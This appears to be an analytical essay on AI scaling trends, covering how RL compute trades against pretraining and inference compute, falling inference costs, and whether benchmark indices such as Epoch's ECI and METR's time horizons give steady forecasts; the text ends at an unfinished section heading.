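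Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Ord works out what it would take to get an equivalent improvement from RL alone, starting from xAI's Grok 4, which trained on 200,000 processors. xAI would have to replace every processor with five data centres the size of the original and run them on five years of the world's electricity.

Ord calls his step to pretraining an educated guess. It combines two estimates, so their errors multiply. If 100 times more training were worth only 300 times more inference, the answer would fall from 1,000,000 to 90,000. Also counting points on the o1 chart lowers it to about 30,000. The board-game result may not apply at all, since searching ahead in a game is quite a different use of extra compute from writing a longer answer with a language model.

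His main conclusion, that RL compute alone won't soon provide a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, holds despite errors of this size. If compute grows fourfold a year, a 30,000-fold increase takes more than seven years and a 1,000,000-fold increase takes ten.

### What one more operation is worth

Ord's rate compares multiples, so it doesn't fix the value of a single operation. That depends on how much of each kind of compute a developer already uses. If P is pretraining compute and R is RL compute, his rate corresponds to

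score = constant + 3k × log P + k × log R

where k is the gain from each unit of log R. A small addition to R raises the score in proportion to k/R, and the same addition to P raises it in proportion to 3k/P. One extra operation of RL therefore replaces P/(3R) operations of pretraining.

| RL compute as a share of pretraining compute | Pretraining operations replaced by one more RL operation |
|---|---|
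| 0.1% | 333 |
| 1% | 33 |
| 10% | 3.3 |
| 100% | 0.33 |
| 1,000% | 0.033 |

At the same rate, an extra unit of compute helps much more in RL than in pretraining if a developer has barely started RL, but less if the developer already uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining. It helps equally in either when R is a third of P, so a developer who followed the formula would put a quarter of all training compute into RL, whatever the total.

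Researchers who have modelled the split directly find that the best share for RL varies. Shen and colleagues combined their chess law with the Chinchilla formula to calculate the best division for budgets between 10^17 and 10^21 operations, and the share for RL rose with the budget. They didn't train models to test these splits, and their largest budget is about a hundred-thousandth of a leading company's. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) adds a middle stage, in which the model learns from worked examples. Pretraining takes the largest share there, and the best share for RL rises at first and then falls. It also rises when the worked examples contain more errors. So the exchange rate probably depends on budget size and data quality, and a single number can hold only over a limited range.

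These formulas also assume that a model learns the same things in both stages. Some skills, such as operating a particular program over hundreds of steps, hardly appear in ordinary text. A developer who wants them may devote far more than a quarter of the budget to RL, even if pretraining is the better way to raise an average score.

### Does inefficiency explain the slope?

Ord connects the large amount of RL compute needed to replace pretraining compute to how little a model learns from each attempt. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token, while in RL it may get a single score after writing thousands of them. He estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

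A reader objected that a constant inefficiency would not explain RL's shallower slope. If RL needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to reach any given score, its curve would shift right by four factors of ten on a logarithmic compute axis, but each tenfold increase in compute would still add as many points as it does in pretraining. Inefficiency can make the slope shallower only if it gets worse during training.

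Ord accepted the point and suggested that longer answers could be part of the explanation. In DeepSeek's report on its R1 model, average answer length rose roughly linearly during training, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. A score that rises with the logarithm of the number of steps would then rise half as much for a tenfold increase in compute as for a tenfold increase in steps.

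This would account for a factor of two. Ord estimates that RL needs three times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining, which leaves the factor of 1.5 that he took from the board-game study and the Epoch AI report. The reader guessed that the true total is between 1.5 and 2, so 100 times more pretraining compute would be equivalent to 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute. The explanation also implies that developers could recover some of the loss by limiting answer length, but they would lose some of the benefit of longer reasoning.

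### Epoch AI's objections

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepted much of Ord's framing but advised treating the 10,000-fold figure "with a grain of salt". The slopes come from a few points on company charts, and outsiders don't know the details that could have affected the slopes. The labelled axis that Ord found removes the doubt about the range of compute, but there are still only a few points.

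A stronger objection is that better algorithms can increase the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. In one published comparison, that gain was more than twice as large with a newer RL recipe as with GRPO, the method DeepSeek had used. If OpenAI improved on o1's recipe by a similar factor, RL would add 30 points per tenfold increase instead of 15, and the 10,000-fold figure would fall to 100-fold, the same as for inference. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a tiny part of training costs.

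Epoch AI acknowledges that the comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3, and a recipe whose scores rise steeply may reach its ceiling sooner. The reader's objection to Ord applies here too. A recipe that halves the compute needed to reach every score saves compute, but it shifts the curve without making it steeper. Much of the work since o3 has gone into extending RL beyond mathematics and programming, and a slope on AIME would not measure the benefit of that work.

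Both sides agree that RL lets a model make good use of longer answers, which makes any exchange rate between RL and inference hard to interpret. Ord's earlier post, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the version of Sonnet 3.5 that he took to be its base. He separated the gain at the base model's answer length from the gain that came from longer answers.

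| Test | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens. Ord concludes that most of the benefit of RL requires extra inference compute every time the model is used. The measurements support this, but they don't justify crediting the middle column to inference alone, because nobody has shown that the base model could have gained those 28 points by writing 30 times as much without the extra training. Epoch AI makes a similar point about long software tasks, which some models couldn't complete with any amount of inference until they had more RL. Such tasks have no exchange rate between RL and inference, because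 the model needs both.

### The falling cost of a fixed ability

Epoch AI also disputes how long the extra cost lasts. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for a similar score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI put the general trend at very roughly a 5- to 10-fold drop a year.

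A larger study that September, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), found a faster rate. The lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks fell about 13-fold a year. The decline was fastest for newly reached scores, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. In the most striking example, the cost of scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. That is about 80-fold a year, but it reflects the early, fast phase and is a poor guide to later declines.

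The rate also depends heavily on the test. Roodman and Bye found rates of 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.23-fold on AIME 2024. Epoch AI warned in February that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models trained to imitate larger ones, because such models tend to be more brittle outside the tests.

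Suppose Ord is right that a gain the size of a GPT generation requires 1,000 times more inference. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the cost of that ability returns to the old level in about two years and eight months. If they fall 4.7-fold a year, it takes about four and a half years. A company with a fixed task can wait for the price to fall, but one that always needs the best available model keeps paying the high initial price.

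Ord asked how much ability improves with more RL training compute, but the studies above measure how cheaply users can get an ability that already exists. Using falling prices to show that RL scaling works well would therefore be a metric switch.

### Growth from a small base

RL improved models quickly in 2024 and 2025, even though performance rises slowly with RL compute, because developers had hardly begun to spend on it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on the RL stage instead of $0.1 million was "enough to get huge gains". If RL started at 0.1 percent of pretraining compute and grew tenfold every four months while pretraining stayed the same, it would match pretraining compute after a year.

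| Month | Pretraining | RL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 1.001 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

In the first year, RL compute grows a thousandfold, or tenfold every four months, while total training compute only doubles. The next tenfold increase in RL compute would multiply the total by 5.5, and later ones would multiply it by nearly ten each. Few companies could pay for that in four months. Once RL is a large part of the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget does. If the budget grows fourfold a year, each further tenfold increase in RL compute takes about 20 months, five times as long as before.

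At Ord's 15 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, RL adds 45 points in the first year and about 9 points a year after that. Total training compute only doubles in that first year. If the developer divides the next doubling evenly between the stages, RL adds 4.5 points, plus whatever the extra pretraining contributes. A forecast based on total compute would therefore have been wrong by a large factor, even though the law for RL held exactly throughout.

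Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, written in 2025 soon after o3's release, examined how long RL compute could keep growing as fast as it had between o1 and o3, when it rose tenfold in four months. It estimated that DeepSeek spent about 6 × 10^23 operations on RL for R1, or 20 percent of the compute it had used for pretraining. The largest training runs of the time exceeded 10^26 operations. If RL compute grew tenfold every three to five months, it would reach that scale in 7 to 11 months. Epoch AI therefore expected RL compute to catch up with the largest training runs by 2026, after which its growth would slow to the overall rate of about fourfold a year.

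The initial ratio of RL to pretraining compute was uncertain. NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as R1, although its RL took less than 1 percent of the compute used to pretrain its base model. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the share was below 0.01 percent. Both models were first trained on solutions written by other reasoning models, so they benefited indirectly from the RL used to train those models.

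### How large is RL's share now?

xAI appears to have reached parity before Epoch AI's date. A chart at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that the company used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Google was nowhere near that with Gemini 2.5 Pro, if Kourabi and Patel's estimate of less than 5 percent for all later training is right. In November 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity but were probably close.

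The clearest figures for 2026 come from Cursor, which makes a programming tool and trains its own models for it. Digital Applied, a marketing firm's blog, reports that Cursor gave its Composer 1.5 model 20 times more RL than the previous version, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that 85 percent of the compute went to Cursor's own training. That would be almost six times what the Chinese company Moonshot AI had used to train the base model. According to Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, the 85 percent includes other kinds of training as well as RL.

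Cursor's split is also a poor guide to other companies, because Cursor started from a model whose weights Moonshot had already published. Cursor didn't pay for that model's pretraining, so nearly all of its spending was bound to go into the later stages. A company that pays for both has to choose how to divide its spending between them.

For the largest developers, the public evidence is indirect. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Anthropic's chief science officer said most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training. This limits the total but doesn't show how Anthropic divided it between pretraining and RL. Lambert told an audience at Cornell in November 2026 that complete post-training (everything after pretraining) was becoming too expensive for most researchers, much as pretraining had by early 2023. His remark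 is consistent with a large increase in RL compute, but it doesn't show that RL now uses more compute than pretraining.

Epoch AI's forecast was therefore right for at least one large developer and plausible for the rest. Checking it properly would require companies to publish the split and say whether it covers experiments as well as the final training run.

### What happens after RL catches up?

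Ord expected the easy gains to end soon. His October post allowed for one more tenfold increase in RL beyond GPT-5, and his November paper allowed for one or two. He thought developers might then lose the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. His figures supported this conclusion only if pretraining stayed stalled, but OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026.

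*Slowdown After 2028*, also from 2025, places the limit later and attributes it to money. It estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year. Cheaper computing contributed a factor of about 1.4, and larger budgets contributed the rest. A system for 2026 would cost $22 billion to $28 billion, one for 2028 about $140 billion, and one for 2030 about $770 billion. According to the essay, the last figure is out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Once budgets stop growing, compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, and a tenfold increase takes almost seven years. Repeating the 2,000-fold growth of 2022 to 2028 would take until about 2050.

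Text would run short at about the same time. The largest models of 2028 could need 1,400 trillion tokens if they use a sparse design, in which only a small part of the model works on each token. Developers might have 100 trillion, and repeating them 14 times would probably not work well, according to the essay. RL could take over from pretraining if it creates new abilities, but there was no public evidence that it did so at scale when the essay appeared.

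Replies to the essay mostly dispute the timing. One commenter expects progress to trail compute by a few years, so a compute slowdown by 2029 would become obvious only in 2031 or 2032. Another estimates compute growth from chip supply instead of budgets and gets about 1.56-fold a year after the slowdown. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of 22.

Budgets were still rising quickly in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, while the total computing power of all AI chips sold grows about 2.5-fold a year. The leading companies can outgrow the supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If its spending keeps tripling and a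 dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, its compute will grow 4.2-fold a year and reach half of the world total in the second half of 2028. Because other companies want chips too, growth would probably have to slow before then or soon after. You (2026), who estimated OpenAI's share, thinks that scaling beyond the next few years would require an economic transformation. The limits on chip supply and on budgets therefore imply nearly the same date for a slowdown.

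Models could also keep improving by using more compute per answer. Tillman observes that some recent models keep improving when they spend far more compute on a task than they did in training. Developers then don't have to pay for the whole increase during training, but users pay for it with every answer. Ord doubts that many consumers would, since 1,000 times more inference would raise the price of a $20 monthly subscription from less than a dollar a day to several hundred dollars a day. Businesses might pay if the model completes work that would otherwise take an expert several weeks. Even then, the first users would bear most of the cost. In Epoch AI's example, if prices fall tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it costs $500 two years later.

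For the next year or two, growth in both pretraining and RL compute seems more likely than a slowdown or a reliance on inference alone. Kourabi and Patel expect OpenAI to benefit from larger pretraining runs again. Even Cursor, which had gained a lot from RL on another developer's model, announced that it was training a much larger one from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

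By Ord's exchange rate, it makes sense for a company that uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining to increase both together. Increasing RL alone tenfold would multiply its total training compute by 5.5. Increasing both tenfold would multiply the total by ten but bring four times the gain of increasing RL alone, three-quarters of it from pretraining, provided the company can find enough new text.

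## Do benchmark scores and task lengths give a steadier trend than compute does?

Estimates of how much pretraining compute RL compute replaces differ enormously, and companies rarely publish how much they use of either. Some forecasters therefore ignore compute and plot what the best models can do against the date, then extend the line, much as Moore did with component counts. If developers shift spending from pretraining to RL because RL improves models more per dollar, capabilities could keep improving at the same pace. But this method needs a measure of capability that stays usable long enough to show a trend.

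### Why one benchmark can't carry a long trend

FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems with known answers, appeared in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5 percent. GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 problems in one run and eight across two runs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98. A straight line through the first and last scores rises 6.6 percentage points a month and passes 100 percent in October 2026.

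Those two scores also come from different versions of the test. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, version 2 dates from June 2026 and has 43 Tier 4 problems, two of them public. Epoch AI bases the main score on the private ones, so 97.6 percent means 40 out of 41. Replacing a few problems can't explain such a large rise, but the next model can solve only one more problem, however much better it is.

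Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation too. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of those 28 and 55 percent of the 20 Epoch AI had kept back. Leaked answers would have produced the opposite pattern, although there are too few problems for the difference to mean much.

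According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A ten-year trend would need at least four benchmarks in succession, and a score of 50 percent means something different on each.

### Joining 41 benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the capability index behind the earlier comparisons of loss and ability. Epoch AI calculates it from 41 benchmarks. Each model has one number, its capability C, and each benchmark has two, a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

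score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it, and the benchmark's slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises by 20 points on WeirdML, from 39 to 59 percent, and by 47 points on ARC-AGI, from 25 to 72 percent.

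Nobody can observe capability or difficulty directly, so Epoch AI estimates both by finding the values that best fit all the scores. Models tested on both an old and a new benchmark link the two. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1 and the old one has a difficulty of 120. Model X scores 73 percent on the old benchmark, which puts its capability at 130. It scores 12 percent on the new one, which puts that benchmark's difficulty at 150. If model Y then scores 50 percent on the new benchmark, its capability is also 150.

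This is a splice, and errors in it carry forward. Suppose X would have scored 62 percent on the old benchmark if its developer hadn't trained it on very similar tasks. X then belongs at 125, and the new benchmark and Y both belong at 145, so the index overstates the progress from earlier models to Y by five points. Developers have had more time to train for old benchmarks than for new ones, so such errors would tend to accumulate, like chain drift in a price index. Epoch AI reduces the risk by fitting all the models and benchmarks at once, as a multilateral price index does. But old models score near zero on new benchmarks and new models score near 100 percent on old ones, so most of the useful comparisons are still between models and benchmarks of about the same age.

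Epoch AI fixes the scale of its index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the size of a point is a convention. It gives every other model a 90 percent range relative to those two. The index also has no natural zero, so doubling a score has no meaning, and the index's trend is a number of points per year.

Some critics think benchmark scores can only rank models, not show how far apart they are. If that is right, nobody can tell from the scores whether progress is accelerating, because stretching the top of the scale would turn steady progress into acceleration without changing the ranking. A formula relating scores to capability fixes the spacing, but only if it describes that relationship correctly.

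### From human hours to a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a more intuitive unit, the time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI agent completes with a given probability, where length is the time a human expert takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures:

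log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and a and b are fitted numbers. The 50 percent horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. If b is 0.6 and this horizon is two hours, the agent should succeed on 65 percent of one-hour tasks and 35 percent of four-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon is only 24 minutes, so the reported horizon depends heavily on the required success rate.

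Finally, METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic axis against the models' release dates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that the horizon calculation doesn't use these dates. The exponential growth therefore isn't an artefact of the formula.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would, METR (2026) explains. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

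| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 |

The last row comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Its interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or about 16 months of progress at METR's estimated rate since 2023. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The time-horizon metric had begun to saturate a little over a year after METR introduced it.

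### How far the published trend moved

In January, METR (2026) added 73 tasks to its set, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It then retested 14 of the 33 models it had measured before and published both sets of results.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
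| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The longest trend hardly moved, partly because METR kept the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it hadn't retested. The trend from 2023 became steeper. At its start, the estimate for the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and at its end, the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The doubling time became 20 percent shorter, which METR describes as 20 percent faster progress, but the number of doublings per year rose by 26 percent. The uncertainty ranges for the doubling time overlap considerably, at 129 to 211 days before the revision and 107 to 161 after it.

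The choice of starting year affects the forecast more than the choice of tasks does. Applied to Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours, the three new rates, each fitted from a different starting year, give horizons of 19, 37 and 93 hours a year later. Changing the tasks while keeping 2023 as the starting year moves the forecast only from 25 hours to 37.

METR acknowledged that the revision involved a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". Readers can see the effect of the change because 14 models were measured both ways. Others have described the trend less carefully. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in the original plot as four months, but METR's figure was seven.

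Old values can also change without new tasks. In March, METR (2026) reported a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. The first four rows of the table of horizons predate the correction. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 20 percent drop equals about six weeks of progress, which matters little for the trend.

### Do errors in the human times matter?

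METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Timing people on long tasks requires a lot of expert work. For example, two attempts at each of 50 tasks would take 3,200 hours if each attempt lasted 32 hours.

If every recorded human time were double the true time, correcting the error would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested several sources of error, and none changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent.

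Only errors that grow or shrink with task length can change the slope. METR may have used more skilled people for harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

Nguyen and Fithian refitted the results of 26 AI systems with a curve that could bend, and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth after GPT-4 thus took less improvement than it appears to. But Claude Sonnet 3.7's horizon was already above 30 minutes, and Opus 4.5's, nine months later, was more than five times as long, a doubling time of less than four months.

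### More tokens, better tools and well-chosen tasks

Neither index plots compute, so a model can score higher on both by using more of it on each task. METR checks that an agent has a large enough token budget, which makes sense for measuring what the agent can do. But the trend then follows the best performance regardless of cost, much as the standard transistor chart follows the largest chips. Because the cost of a given level of ability falls quickly, the trend at a fixed price could rise just as fast but reach each level somewhat later.

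The software around a model also affects its score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent for $26,000 when it could carry forward only its own notes. With software that also preserved its reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9 percent for $19,000. OpenAI quotes the higher score in its announcement. A trend that used the first setup for one model and the second for the next would show a large gain even if the models were identical.

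A harder problem is that both measures favour tasks a program can check, and developers can use the same kind of task for RL. In the original METR suite, only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, and their topics were public, so a company could have improved its models' horizon, even unintentionally, by training them on a few skills.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

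Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. Naam estimates from ECI scores that the best models' 80 percent horizon is 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for its internal research work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted.

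The size of these ratios is hard to interpret because the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation beyond the range that METR's tasks could measure, and some of the companies' real tasks may have been impossible. METR found similar exponential trends in several other domains, though with very different horizons. Naam's comparison is strong evidence against treating a horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to AI, but weaker evidence against the rate of growth, because it covers only a few months.

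### An acceleration on both measures

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method behind the ECI and proposed using it to detect sudden accelerations in AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tried this in April on four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series and compared their predictions for the following months.

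Progress on the ECI, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks had sped up since 2023. Two straight lines described the trends best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the analysis doesn't establish a precise rate.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their RL on that setting. That result would be expected if the acceleration in the other measures came partly from more inference and from training aimed at particular kinds of task. But WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration could have gone undetected.

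Progress at Anthropic then seems to have sped up again. METR estimates that progress on an internal version of the ECI has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (EconoTimes, 2026, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*). The recent trend is 29 points a year (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*), which implies about 15 points a year before the speed-up. METR's broader estimate of the speed-up in capabilities is about 1.3-fold to 3-fold (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

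The slope depends on which models one counts. dprkay found that the data also fit well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, so outsiders can't settle the matter. Anthropic was also catching up with OpenAI in late 2025, so its acceleration may overstate the industry's.

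The agreement between the ECI and METR's horizon is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be, because both rely heavily on programming and other work that a program can check. Still, an error in METR's human timings is unlikely to explain the trend they share, because the ECI doesn't use those timings.

### Time or effective compute?

Even forecasters who accept the time horizon as the output disagree about what to plot it against. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has called METR's measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. In the December 2025 update of the group's forecasting model, the horizon depends on effective compute, which combines physical compute with algorithmic progress, so the horizon grows more slowly if growth in effective compute slows.

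Suppose effective compute has grown tenfold a year while the horizon has doubled every 131 days, which is 2.8 doublings a year. If budgets tighten and effective compute grows only fourfold a year, extrapolating from compute gives 1.7 doublings a year, or one every seven months. Extrapolating from time still gives 2.8. After three years, the horizon forecast from time is ten times as long as the one forecast from compute.

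One critic of the update argued that a straight line against time would predict better until investment stopped or AI sped up research enormously. The critic guessed that the update's method would have predicted badly if applied to semiconductors in 1990. A chart of chip progress up to about 2010 showed a poor fit with annual revenue and investment, a much better fit with cumulative investment, and a slightly better fit still with calendar years.

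The critic argued that the date predicts progress well, even though time itself improves nothing, because many influences push in opposite directions and roughly cancel out. For example, ideas get harder to find, but better chips help engineers design the next generation. Another commenter noted that researchers had demonstrated the basis of today's most advanced lithography in 1986, yet few forecasters in 1990 would have foreseen where it led. Forecasters could extend a straight line without knowing about this technology, which a model built from known causes would have missed.

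The objection is weaker than it first appears, because it rests on one rough chart and the critic conceded that cumulative investment would probably predict better after 2010, when the original trend faded and spending slowed. Before then, investment and time mostly rose together, so it is hard to tell from the data which predicts better. Nagy and colleagues had the same difficulty separating Wright's law from a trend over time. Others asked the critic why a moderate change in investment wouldn't bend the trend if a large one would break it. One of them also argued that chips follow Wright's law, whereas a model's horizon depends on the scale of its inputs.

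The choice of input matters little for a forecast of a year or so, as long as effective compute keeps growing at its usual rate. Beyond about 2028, when chip supply and budgets are likely to slow the growth of physical compute, effective compute is the better input because it would explain why the trend slows.

The critic's exception for AI that speeds up research may already apply. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that if overall progress doubled because of better algorithms alone, algorithms must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. The figure would be three if algorithms and physical compute had each contributed half of the earlier growth. METR thinks AI probably caused much of the acceleration at Anthropic, but the published evidence isn't decisive.

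### Did the trends survive the move to RL?

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, after OpenAI had released o1. The straight line before that date is weak evidence that the measure can survive a change of input, because its designers could already see most of the line. Results since then are a better test. METR reported in January 2026 that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, compared with the 2.4-fold growth expected from the original seven-month doubling time.

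METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) also reported a faster trend, based only on data from 2024 and 2025, which would bring the forecast date for month-long tasks forward by about two and a half years. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, puts that faster rate at one doubling every three to five months, based on six data points. This implies growth of between 3.5-fold and 8-fold over nine months, a range that includes the actual result. The faster forecast succeeded, though METR had given two rates and the slower one was the headline.

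Forecasts that allowed for a change of pace have missed in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had thought that much more RL might plausibly bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. At the time, METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon for the end of the year, slightly above the long-run trend, but by March thought that was much too low.

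Results for models that answer without written reasoning give a stronger reason not to ignore inputs. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, researchers forecast that the time horizon of such models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was probably already at 15 to 40 minutes. OpenAI's pretraining loss, which tracks this ability, had begun to fall much faster in February 2026. Someone watching that input could have suspected that the old trend was about to break.

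Progress on tasks that a program can check continued through the move to RL and sped up. A favourable choice of measure does not fully explain this, because METR named its measure in advance and growth could easily have stalled in 2025. But the pace was less steady than a single straight line suggests, since the estimated doubling time ranges from 196 days to 89 depending on where the data start. The chosen tasks also favoured RL, and there is much less evidence of a comparable trend in work that requires judgment.

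The early 2026 forum post also forecast that horizons would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizable share of compute spending. Anthropic's internal index shows no slowdown up to October 2026. METR's January tasks can't test the forecast because in May they stopped giving reliable values for the best models.

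## How should a scaling forecast be written so that it can fail?

In May 2026, METR's tasks stopped giving reliable values for the best models, so those measurements could no longer settle forecasts about the time horizon. A forecaster can't always prevent this, but can decide in advance what should happen to the forecast if it happens. A forecaster who writes only "Scaling will continue through 2028" leaves that decision until 2028, when they will already know which measures kept rising.

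### Forecasts that nobody could score

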